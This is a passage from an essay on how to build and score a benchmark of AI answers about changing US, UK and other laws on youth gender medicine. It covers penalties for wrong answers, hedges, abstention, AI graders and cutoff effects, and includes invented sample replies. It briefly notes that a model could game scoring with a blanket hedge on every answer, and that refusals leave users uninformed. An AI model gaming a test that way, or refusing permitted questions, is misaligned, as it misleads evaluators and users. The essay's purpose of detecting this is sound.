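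Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a topic closer to youth gender medicine, looking for bias in four models' answers on LGBTQIA+ health. They wrote pairs of medical prompts, one that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and one that did not, and medically trained reviewers rated the replies. The Daneshjou Lab published the ratings. The reviewers found something inappropriate in roughly half of the replies, whether or not the prompt mentioned an identity, and inaccuracy was the most common reason. The pairs work well for testing whether a patient's identity changes the medical answer. But the study has no legal questions like those in the abortion audit and no answer keys tied to a jurisdiction and a date, so it can't show whether a model gives the current law, an old one or another state's.

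## How to score hedged, outdated and confidently wrong answers

The abortion audit required yes-or-no answers and marked each one right or wrong. Most people get longer replies from chatbots. A reply may give last year's law with a warning that it could be out of date, or the right answer for a reason that was never true. A grading scheme needs a rule for scoring each of these.

Kansas is a good example because the correct answer there has changed twice. A test question could read: "On 1 June 2026, could a doctor in Wichita lawfully start a new 15-year-old patient on puberty blockers for gender dysphoria? Name the law or court order that decides this, and its date." The answer is yes, because about two weeks earlier a state judge had blocked officials from enforcing the state's ban. The ban had not been removed from the statutes, so the question needs a note that "lawfully" means state officials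 could not have enforced a ban against the doctor that day. Every question in the set should have the same note, because including it only in some would hint at a court order.

The table grades seven invented replies. *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Reply | Claim | Law or date cited | Stated confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Kansas banned this in 2025, but in May 2026 a state judge blocked officials from enforcing the ban." | Correct | Right | Unqualified | 1 |
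| "Yes, a doctor there could prescribe them." | Correct | Missing | Unqualified | 1 |
| "No. In March 2026 Senate Bill 63 prohibited it, but a court may have blocked the law since." | Outdated | Right for March | Useful hedge | 0 |
| "No. Senate Bill 63 prohibits it." | Outdated | Real law, court order missing | Unqualified | −*L* |
| "No. The US Supreme Court outlawed it in every state in June 2025." | Never true | False | Unqualified | −*L* |
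| "Laws vary by state and can change, so ask a lawyer." | None | None | Empty hedge | 0 |
| "I can't help with questions about medical treatment for minors." | None | None | Refusal | 0 |

### Marking the claim, the source and the confidence

The grader checks the claim against the question's list of past and current answers and marks it correct, outdated or never true. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, stores each old answer next to the new one for this purpose.

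The mark for the law or date shows whether the model had a good reason for its claim. More than one date may be acceptable. For the Kansas ban, a grader could accept either the month legislators overrode the veto or the date the law took effect. For the court order, "May 2026" is exact enough.

Some benchmarks combine these marks into one number, which can produce odd results. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Bangladeshi customs rules issued between 1969 and 2025. Each superseded rule stays correct for its own period, so most questions depend on finding the version for a given date. If the answer key for a free-form question has one date, a reply with the right date scores half a mark, plus another half if its meaning is right. A reply with a wrong or missing date scores zero, even if the rest of it is right.

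On the Kansas question, that formula would give half a mark to "No, a judge upheld the ban in May 2026" and nothing to "Yes, a judge blocked the ban in April 2026", although the second answer would leave a family better informed. The formula makes sense for customs rules, where the skill being tested is finding the right version. When the question is about what a doctor could do, the claim should be scored first.

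The main score therefore depends on the claim, and a separate figure gives the share of replies in which both the claim and the cited law or order are right. The second reply in the table gets full marks on the main score but doesn't count toward that share.

A grader also has to distinguish a reply that makes no claim from one that says something does not exist. "No court had blocked Tennessee's surgery ban" is a claim, and a correct one. Models often get this kind of answer wrong. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included questions to which the right answer was that nobody fitted the description. Even when given the relevant records, GPT-4o got 62.4% of these questions right and Mixtral-8x7B got 7.8%.

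### Hedges that earn credit

A hedge earns credit only if it gives the date when the claim held or identifies what may have changed since. The third reply in the table does both, so a reader would know to look for a court order issued after March 2026, and would find one. "Laws can change" earns no credit because it is true of every law in the test and gives the reader nothing to look for. Most chatbot replies in the abortion pilot advised consulting a professional, so giving credit for such phrases would reward models for wording they use routinely.

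Credit here means avoiding the penalty. The third reply scores 0 instead of −*L* because it makes no firm claim about 1 June, and 0 rather than 1 because the person still doesn't have the answer.

A claim that was never true still gets the penalty when it is hedged, as in "The Supreme Court outlawed it in 2025, though that may have changed." A claim with a false date gets the penalty too. The reply "as of June 2026, officials can enforce the ban" attaches the wrong month to an old rule, which makes it more misleading than the same claim with no date.

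A useful hedge should not lower a correct reply's score. "Yes, a judge blocked the ban in May, but the state said it would appeal" is a better answer than the same reply without the last clause, but both score 1.

"I think the answer is no, but I'm not sure" is harder to score. It tells the reader to be careful but not where to look, so it gets no credit under this rule. A reader could reasonably object that it is still better than a flat "no". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, say it would be desirable to adapt existing tests to phrases such as "I would guess". One way is to ask the model for a percentage and check whether the answers it rates at 80% are right about 80% of the time. That is a useful measure, but it needs many answers at each level of confidence, which a small test set would not have.

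A model could escape most penalties by adding "as of 2024, though a court may have acted since" to every answer. To detect this, the tester can compare how often the model hedges on rules that changed with how often it hedges on control items, whose answers did not change. If the two rates are about equal, the hedges don't help users decide which answers to check. A closed-book model has no information about a change made after its training cutoff, but its training data may well include the lawsuit that led to the change, so the tester can reasonably expect some difference between the rates.

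### What a bare yes or no hides

As with the earlier Kansas questions, a bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show why the model gave that answer, so the grader can't tell whether a wrong answer is outdated or invented.

Once a rule has changed, both "yes" and "no" have been correct answers to a yes-or-no question about it at some time. A wrong answer with no explanation then always matches an earlier or later version of the rule, so the grader can never identify it as invented. On a control item, where the rule hasn't changed, the wrong answer was never correct, so the grader would always class it as invented. Sorting these bare answers into outdated and invented would therefore only separate the questions whose rules changed from those whose rules didn't.

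The remedy is to ask for the law or order and its date in the same prompt. TDBench, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, asked models for each answer and the dates behind it. One of its datasets covered same-sex marriage law. *Answer accuracy* is the share of replies with the right answer, and *answer-time accuracy* is the share in which the answer and every required date are right.

| Model | Answer right | Answer and dates right |
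|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.4% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.6% | 44.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84.3% | 29.8% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 28.6% |
| Average of all eight models | 83.5% | 40.7% |

Granite scored highest of the eight models on answers alone and lowest when the dates also had to be right. It was also the smallest of the five models in the table. The most likely explanation is that a model can often guess a country's current position on same-sex marriage without having learned when the law changed. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but Granite's drop from first to last is a good reason to ask for dates.

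Multiple-choice questions can also hide outdated answers. In evolveQA, a 2025 benchmark built from dated updates by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization, models often picked the current answer from a list but gave the outdated one when writing in their own words. This comes from *ViAdminShift*'s summary, which gives no percentages. Seeing the newer answer in a list may make a model more likely to choose it, while without a list the model may favour whichever answer appeared more often in training. People who ask a chatbot about Kansas don't supply a list of options, so free-text answers should count for more.

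### Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods confidently, because developers select models that score well on such tests. Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and state the scoring in the prompt:

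- a correct answer earns 1;
- "I don't know" earns 0; and
- a wrong answer loses *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

Suppose that a model's answer has probability *q* of being right. Its expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

Multiplying the expected score for answering by 1 − *t* gives *q* − *t*, so the score is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which doesn't fit its formula. The 2026 journal version correctly gives it as 3.

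The journal version states the same rule as a reward. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. One version is a rescaling of the other, so they always rank models in the same order. Kalai and colleagues think the reward is easier to understand. If *t* is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The size of the penalty can decide which model comes first. Suppose that model A answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Their scores are then:

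A = 70 − 30*L*

B = 60 − 10*L*

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Model A | Model B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 30 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | −30 | 0 |

The ranking flips when the penalty passes 0.5. If the two models agree on the 70 questions that B answers, A gets 10 of the other 30 right and 20 wrong. Those extra answers are right a third of the time, so they are worth giving only if the threshold is below a third. A penalty of 0.5 puts the threshold at exactly a third.

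Something similar happened with real models. For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions. The table gives scores per 100 questions, with the shares of wrong answers and abstentions calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score at *L* = 1, rule not stated | Score at *L* = 1, rule stated |
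|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 7 | 14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 came last on correct answers by 12 points. When wrong answers carried a penalty of 1 but the prompt didn't state this rule, it came second because it had left a third of the questions unanswered. When the prompt stated the rule, all four models' scores rose and Claude was last again. The researchers used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison, so the ranking matters less than how easily it changed.

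Even though the prompt stated the rule, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Stating the rule does not guarantee that a model follows it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

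Moon also told the models how likely their own answer was to be right, then asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the stated threshold and 0 means ignoring it. This may be a weakness of small models, since the four leading models in the 2026 paper did abstain more as the threshold rose. A tester who saw only the 91% would have thought the small models were weighing the penalty, but most of the effect came from one line about format.

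A test on gender medicine should therefore use the same wording about abstention for every model and ask each question at two or more thresholds. If a model declines a question at a 50% threshold but answers it at 90%, it is not applying the rule, whatever its total score. Moon found inconsistent decisions of this kind on up to 40% of questions in a single model.

The test also needs a run with no scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and a parent in Wichita won't give one either. This run shows what answer that parent would get, and the run with a stated rule shows whether the model can be more careful when told to.

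No single penalty for wrong answers is correct. A wrong "yes" could expose a doctor to discipline, and a wrong "no" could make a family give up on treatment or travel to another state for it. Kalai and colleagues note that an ideal penalty would reflect likely harm, but that this depends on the application and the users. Publishing scores at penalties of 0, 1 and 3 seems better than trying to justify one value.

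### The same seven replies under other benchmarks

SimpleQA has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The third grade separates a model that guesses from one that abstains, but people often report accuracy alone, which hides this difference. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gets over three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors.

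Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put the penalty into the headline score. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law and health, and tells models that it is better to abstain than to give a wrong answer. For *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions, it reports:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

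Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Model A above would score 40 and model B 50. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get fully right. It would be 100% for A and 25% for B, a much wider gap than the one between their index scores.

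When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and got 36% of the questions right. GPT-5 on its high setting got 39% right, but its hallucination rate of 81% means it got about 49% of the questions wrong, which puts its index near −10. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and anyone choosing a model can find current scores on the website of Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark.

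FreshQA, a question set from 2023 whose makers regularly update the answers, has two grading modes. A reply passes relaxed grading if its main answer is right, even with minor errors around it, but fails strict grading if it contains any false or outdated claim. On 1 June 2026, the reply "Yes, Kansas has no law against it" would pass relaxed grading and fail strict grading. The table applies each benchmark's rules to the seven replies.

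| Reply | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience | FreshQA, relaxed and strict | TDBench, answer only | TDBench, answer and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and dated | Correct | +1 | Pass | Right | Right |
| Correct, no date | Correct | +1 | Pass | Right | Wrong |
| Outdated but flagged | Incorrect | −1 | Fail | Wrong | Wrong |
| Outdated and confident | Incorrect | −1 | Fail | Wrong | Wrong |
| Never true | Incorrect | −1 | Fail | Wrong | Wrong |
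| "Ask a lawyer" | Not attempted | 0 | Fail | Wrong | Wrong |
| Refusal | Not attempted | 0 | Fail | Wrong | Wrong |

None of the four distinguishes between the three wrong replies. The four mostly test whether a model knows a fact, which doesn't require the distinction, but a test of changing law needs it to show what went wrong. evolveQA comes closer because it identifies outdated answers, but *Time Present and Time Past* points out that evolveQA tests only closed-book knowledge and treats superseded values as outdated. Scoring the third reply in the table would need a grader that recognises a rule as correct for March.

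### Whether an outdated answer should cost less than an invented one

The scheme above gives both the same penalty unless the outdated answer has a useful hedge. Not everyone would agree.

The argument for penalizing an outdated answer less is that it contains real information. Someone who reads "Senate Bill 63 prohibits it" can look up the bill and will probably find news of the injunction within minutes, while someone who reads about an imaginary Supreme Court ban may search for a long time before concluding that there isn't one. The outdated answer is also easier to fix, since newer documents may be enough. Kalai and colleagues themselves call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy" because it treats all errors as equally bad.

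The argument against a smaller penalty for outdated answers is that the family in Wichita hears "no" either way. An outdated answer may even do more harm than an invented one, because a real bill number makes it convincing and a quick check confirms that the bill exists. If the score penalizes an old rule half as much as an invented one, a developer also gains less by keeping the model up to date.

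It seems right to penalize outdated and never-true answers equally in a score meant to reflect what users are told. The distinction is mainly useful to whoever has to repair the model, and they can use separate counts of the two errors. Outdated answers that contain real information and warn the user already get a lighter penalty as useful hedges.

The choice of penalty can still change a ranking, so testers should check whether it does. Suppose model C gets 65 questions right, gives 30 outdated answers and invents 5, while model D gets 68 right, gives 5 outdated answers and invents 27. If every error loses one point, D wins by 36 to 30. If an outdated answer loses only half a point, C wins by 45 to 38.5. C wins whenever the deduction for an outdated answer is below 0.76 points. Anyone publishing a comparison of C and D should report this, because a reader who prefers a different penalty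 might pick the other model.

### Caution that leaves the user uninformed

OpenAI's stated ranking, as the 2026 paper describes it, puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That is hard to dispute for a single question, but over a whole test it can reward a useless model. An AI that abstained on every question would score 0 on the Omniscience Index, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues point out that no real model did this. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

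People who want to reward caution can argue that someone who gets no answer from a chatbot will look elsewhere, while someone who gets a wrong answer may stop looking. People who disagree can reply that a parent who is told to ask a lawyer but can't afford one may fall back on an old news story or a forum post, which is no more reliable than the model. Both arguments are guesses about what people do next, and none of these benchmarks measures that.

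The practical solution is to report coverage, the share of questions on which a model makes a claim, next to the score. Model A has 100% coverage and gets 70% of its answers right, while Model B has 70% coverage and gets 86% right. A clinic with staff to handle unanswered questions might prefer B, and someone with nobody else to ask might prefer A.

Some abstentions also help more than others. "I have no information after 2025. Check whether a court has blocked Senate Bill 63" makes no claim about 1 June 2026, so it scores 0, the same as "ask a lawyer", but it tells the parent what to search for. The grader should record whether an abstention names the law or the place to look, and the tester can use that to separate two models with similar scores. It shouldn't earn a fraction of a point, because models could then collect points by listing bills they have no information about.

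Refusals score the same as other abstentions but need a separate count. They usually result from a developer's policy on sensitive subjects, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of whether a model can state Kansas law correctly.

### Checking an AI grader against people

Grading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most testers use another AI model. The alternative is a program that applies fixed rules to the text, like the scorer for the Norwegian test norregel. Such a program always gives the same reply the same grade, but it can misgrade free-form replies. In Moon's study, a rule-based grader agreed with blind human-checked labels on 83.8% of 240 randomly chosen replies, compared with 97.1% for the main AI grader.

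Simple agreement can be misleading when one grade is common. Suppose that 90% of replies are correct. A grader that marked everything correct would agree with people 90% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For the grader that marks everything correct, both values are 90% and kappa is 0. Moon's main grader had a kappa of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

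To check the AI grader on the gender-medicine test, two people who know the law could first label a sample of replies without seeing which model wrote them or how the AI graded them. As with the answer keys, one could support these treatments and the other oppose them. The tester first measures how often the two agree. If they agree on only 85% of hedged replies, the instructions are too vague, and no AI grader can be shown to do better than that. Once the two have settled their differences, the tester compares the AI's marks with the agreed labels, separately for each grade.

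A random sample alone would miss problems with rare grades. If 10 of 200 replies are outdated but flagged, a grader could get all 10 wrong and still agree with people on 95% of the sample. The sample should include about 50 replies of each grade, where that many exist. Even then, a grader that gets 45 of 50 right could have a true accuracy from about 79% to 96%. To estimate overall accuracy, the tester has to weight the accuracy on each grade by how often that grade occurs in the full set.

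Moon also checked 60 replies on which the AI grader and the rule-based grader disagreed. The AI grader matched the labels on 86.7% of these and the rule-based grader on 10%. Checking disagreements is an efficient way to find mistakes, because replies on which two different graders agree are usually easy. Moon then repeated the main analyses with the rule-based grader, and two of the conclusions changed. Testers of gender-medicine answers should likewise repeat their ranking of models with a second, reasonably accurate grader.

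A stronger model is not always a better grader. Jackson and colleagues compared several candidates with human grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively cheap model, over GPT-5. Sobhani and colleagues used a panel of three models and took the majority answer. Each model answered fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply contained a particular date, and a program calculated the score. Two experts who regraded the same answers agreed with the panel 94.21% of the time on average. Separating checking from scoring suits the scheme here, because a model can check whether a reply names Senate Bill 63 without deciding how many points that earns.

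Judging dates seems to be harder than judging answers. Kim and colleagues found that their AI judge was right about dates in 91.1% of the cases they checked by hand. A reply may mention several dates, including the date of the question, and the judge has to pick out the one that supports the claim. Since nearly one judgement in eleven was wrong, a difference of two or three points between models could easily come from the judge's errors.

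An AI grader's own training can also cause scoring errors on this subject. A grader whose training ended before May 2026 may have learned that Kansas was enforcing its ban, and could mark a correct "yes" as wrong despite the answer key. The tester should give the grader the full history of the rule, tell it to use nothing else, and separately measure how often it agrees with human graders on rule changes after its training cutoff.

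The seven Kansas replies can quickly test the grader, since their correct marks are already known. Adding a copy of each with the yes or no reversed and the explanation unchanged would show whether the grader takes the explanation into account or marks only the first word. The test has to be repeated whenever the grading model changes, because otherwise a change in the grader could look like a change in the models under test.

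## A Norwegian test of models with different training cutoffs

A model with a later training cutoff should give fewer outdated answers, because its training data covers more of the recent changes. This is hard to test because newer models differ from older ones in other ways too, and few questions in any test concern rules that changed between two cutoffs. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) tested the idea on Norwegian law in October 2026, with predictions published in advance.

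### How norregel builds and grades its questions

norregel has 916 questions about numbers in Norwegian statutes, regulations and parliamentary decisions. They cover amounts in kroner, percentages, age limits and multiples of the "basic amount" used in national insurance. Each question follows a fixed template and asks what one number was on a stated date. A program extracted the answer keys from the open data of Lovdata, a legal database, along with the dates between which each value applied.

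The 916 questions come from only 97 series, because a rate that changes every year produces one question per year. Nicolaysen excluded 36 questions, some because the key was wrong for the date in the question and some because the provision was ambiguous, which left 880 in the main set. In the final check, a language model extracted 40 of the values again without seeing the keys, and all 40 matched. With a sample that small, up to 9.5% of the keys could still be wrong.

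The grading program reads the last answer line of each reply and puts it in one of four classes:

- correct, if the number equals the key;
- outdated, if it equals an earlier value of the same rule;
- wrong, if it is any other number; or
- uninterpretable, if the line has no number or more than one, or if the model refuses.

The "wrong" category is close to what earlier sections called never-true, but it also includes values that applied only after the date in the question and values that predate the recorded history. In 219 of the 880 questions, the previous value is the same as the key, so a model one version behind still answers correctly. The main comparison uses the 567 questions whose previous value was different.

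Nicolaysen published three main predictions in advance. Outdated answers would be more common for values that took effect after a model's cutoff. Most outdated answers would be the value that the current one had replaced. Models would do worse in Nynorsk than in Bokmål, the other written standard of Norwegian. Publishing predictions first prevents a researcher from running many comparisons and reporting only the one that worked. This protection was incomplete in the first run, because the list of models was published only after Nicolaysen had analysed the results.

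### The first run

| Model | Stated cutoff | Correct | Outdated | Wrong | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 40.2% | 6.5% | 40.9% | 12.4% |
| NB-Llama 8B | Not stated | 8.5% | 1.2% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| NorMistral 7B | Not stated | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

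Of Opus 5.5's 408 wrong answers, 359 were values that appear nowhere in the recorded history of the rule, and the other 49 were values that came later. Another 57 answers, not counted in the 408, were values that were too old, so the model erred in each direction about equally often. It answered 70.8% of the questions about percentages correctly but only 32.9% of those about kroner amounts, perhaps because there are fewer plausible percentages.

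These proportions probably don't carry over to gender medicine. A model can invent thousands of wrong kroner amounts, but it can give only one wrong answer on whether Kansas could enforce its ban. Outdated answers should therefore make up a larger share of the errors in gender medicine.

Haiku 4.5's score of 0.5% does not measure what it knows, because all 30 answers in a sample of its uninterpretable answers were refusals. Nine of NB-Llama's 30 sampled answers contained a single value in a format the program couldn't read, and a more tolerant program raised its score from 8.5% to 11.5%. Nicolaysen could not establish why NorMistral's answers were unreadable. A grader should count refusals and formatting failures separately, since a tester can fix formatting failures by changing the program.

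The first run could not test the main prediction. Only one of the 567 questions concerned a value newer than Opus 5.5's cutoff, and only nine concerned values newer than Sonnet 4.6's. Haiku had 56 questions newer than its cutoff and gave no readable answer to any of them. An overall score is also a poor measure of the effect of cutoffs when about a tenth of the questions or fewer are newer than any given model's cutoff, because the older questions largely determine the ranking.

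### The second run: 17.8 points or 3.9

The next day Nicolaysen published a plan for a second run, which kept the predictions and questions but changed the design so that the main prediction could be tested. This run covered eight models chosen by a preset criterion. The main comparison used five of them: Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and two of Google's Gemma 4 models. Together they gave 115 readable answers about values newer than their cutoffs and 1,877 about older values. Outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for the newer values, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 28.9.

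A check planned in advance reduced this to 3.9 points. The newer values had on average 7.7 to 9.6 different earlier values, depending on the model, while the older ones had about 6.2, so a guess about a newer value was more likely to match an earlier value by accident.

The check counts an answer as outdated only if it equals the most recent value that differs from the key. If matching any earlier value counted, rules with more earlier values would get more outdated answers by chance. For example, a model picking at random from 20 plausible percentages would match an earlier value 40% of the time for a rule with eight earlier values, but 30% of the time for a rule with six. When only one value counts, a random guess has a 5% chance of matching it for either rule.

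| How the gap was calculated | Gap in outdated answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, readable answers only | 17.8 points | 7.7 to 28.9 |
| Older group limited to the 24 months before the cutoff | 8.5 points | −0.7 to 18.4 |
| Refusals and unreadable answers included in the total | 5.2 points | 0.7 to 10.0 |
| Only the most recent different value counts as outdated | 3.9 points | −3.6 to 12.7 |

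The last figure is probably too low. A model whose training data covers 2024 well but 2025 thinly might give the 2024 rate when asked about 2026. The check would not count this real outdated answer, because the 2025 rate is more recent. Across all eight models, only 56% of outdated answers were the most recent superseded value. The true effect may well lie between 3.9 and 17.8 points, but these data can't show that it is above zero once accidental matches are limited. Nicolaysen similarly does not regard the support for the prediction as robust.

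The same problem could affect questions about British law. A wrong answer about which order on private supply was in force in January 2025 could match any of three superseded orders by accident, while Tennessee's drug ban has had far fewer versions. A test set should record how many formerly correct answers each question has.

Refusals also affected the result. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have the same stated cutoff, August 2025, and each got 36 questions about newer values. Opus 4.5 left 30 of them without a readable answer, and Opus 4.6 left one. On readable answers, Opus 4.6's outdated share was 34 points higher for newer values than for older ones. Leaving out refusals would mean judging Opus 4.5 on six answers, so testers should publish outdated answers as a share of all questions and as a share of answered questions.

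norregel is the work of one person, whose company offers evaluations using the unpublished questions. A language model reviewed the paper, and no human reviewer did. Claude Code drafted the paper and the grading program, and half the models in the second run come from the company that makes it. The predictions, analysis code and per-answer classes are public, so outsiders can check much of it.

### Units that a reform left untouched

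norregel has no separate group of rules that stayed the same. *ViAdminShift* does. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and merged or renamed most of its wards, the smallest administrative units. The reform left 11 provinces unchanged, and a few wards in them also kept their names and boundaries. Questions about those wards serve as control items.

The benchmark sorts questions by whether the province changed and whether the ward changed. Seven small models with no information about the reform answered 73–91% correctly where neither had changed. Where both had changed, they answered at most 1% correctly and gave the pre-reform answer 88–95% of the time. Without the unchanged questions as controls, a tester couldn't easily distinguish models with outdated information from models that can't answer this kind of question at all.

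The controls were easy, though. Each question names the unit it asks about, so a model can often answer correctly by repeating the name. A gender-medicine test could make a similar mistake if the answer to every control were "yes, it is allowed", because a model that knew of no bans would get them all right. The test also needs controls whose answer is "no". For example, prescribing puberty blockers privately for early puberty in Britain has been allowed throughout, while starting a new patient on them for gender dysphoria in Nashville has been banned since July 2023.

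Control items also catch models that apply a change too widely. When a question gave a date after the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began assigning wards to a neighbouring province even where the old province's name was still correct. Their accuracy on these wards fell by 18 to 21 points. A test made up only of changed wards would have missed this drop and shown only the improvement from adding the date. In youth gender medicine, the equivalent would be a model that has learned that bans are spreading and reports one in every state.

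*ViAdminShift* also shows that models don't always apply a change they know about. Of 67 models, 20 gave the new province for at least half of the test wards when the question mentioned the reform. But when the question had no date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of old addresses. Some of their other answers are defensible, because a question that names an abolished district could be asking about the old map. Still, an undated test would have made models with recent knowledge look as outdated as models without it.

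Adding "as of" and a month to the question made most models give the new answer again. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 was 74 percentage points less likely to give only the old province when the date was in the question than when today's date was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds before the user's message). Each dated test question should therefore include its date in the wording.

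### Why stated cutoffs mislead

norregel splits its questions at the cutoff each developer states. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the distinction between this reported cutoff and an effective one, the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. Their example is someone who asks for tax advice from a model with a 2023 cutoff, although its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

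Researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best predicted versions from 2019. The researchers traced such gaps to two causes. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions appear many times. Models probably have the same problem with laws, because old summaries of a statute stay online after a court blocks it.

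Those models are now outdated, but later measurements found similar gaps. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which the models' scores dropped.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
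| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 (partial), December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023 (partial), September 2023 |

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested the same Llama model on monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, about two years before its final drop on news questions. A model therefore has different effective cutoffs for different subjects. The cutoff for a county court's order in Kansas may be closer to the one for monthly statistics than to the one for major news.

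Asking a model which facts it knows isn't reliable either. GPT-5 answered 76% of the economic questions correctly but reported knowing only 38% of the facts. It was right on 61% of the facts it reported not knowing.

The gap isn't always large, and the estimated cutoff can be later than the developer's date. Pęzik and colleagues found that Grok 4's score first dropped in November 2024, the cutoff its developer states. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *Re-Search* (2026) cites an estimate of July 2025, two months later than the date in the developer's summary of its data.

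Some models have no stated cutoff, or more than one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Nemotron 3 Ultra has two: its main training data ends in September 2025, and the data from a later stage runs to May 2026. Anthropic describes Haiku 4.5's knowledge as reliable up to February 2025 and its training data as running to July 2025. In norregel, Haiku gave April 2024 as the end of its knowledge in 69 answers.

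*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 financial questions for each month to find when a model's accuracy settles at its lower level, and it still dates some models less precisely than others. A gender-medicine test won't have enough questions to locate a cutoff to the month. It could record the stated cutoff date and any published measurement of the cutoff, then report changes within six months of the stated date as a separate group. The six-month margin is a judgement, and gpt-oss-120b would need a wider one.

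### Comparing two models on the same questions

The first step is to sort each question by the date of the change its answer depends on, which can be much earlier than the date in the question. A question about Nashville on 1 June 2026 depends on a ban from July 2023, so it is an old question for every current model. The table applies this to four changes from earlier sections, using three models' stated cutoffs.

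| Change | Haiku 4.5 (July 2025) | Sonnet 4.6 (January 2026) | Opus 5.5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ban extends to Northern Ireland, August 2024 | Before cutoff | Before cutoff | Before cutoff |
| New Zealand's regulations come into force, December 2025 | After | Just before | Before cutoff |
| Judge blocks the Kansas ban, May 2026 | After | After | Just before |
| New Zealand's High Court rules against the regulations, October 2026 | After | After | After |

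Comparing each model's score on changes after its own cutoff would be unfair, because three changes came after Haiku's cutoff and only one after Opus 5.5's. The models need to answer the same questions. The most informative questions are about changes between the two cutoffs, since only the model with the later cutoff could have learned about them from training. This advantage holds only in a closed-book test, because search could give both models the same new documents.

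Even on those questions, the newer model may do better because it is better overall. Control items and older changes help estimate that general advantage. The scores below are invented.

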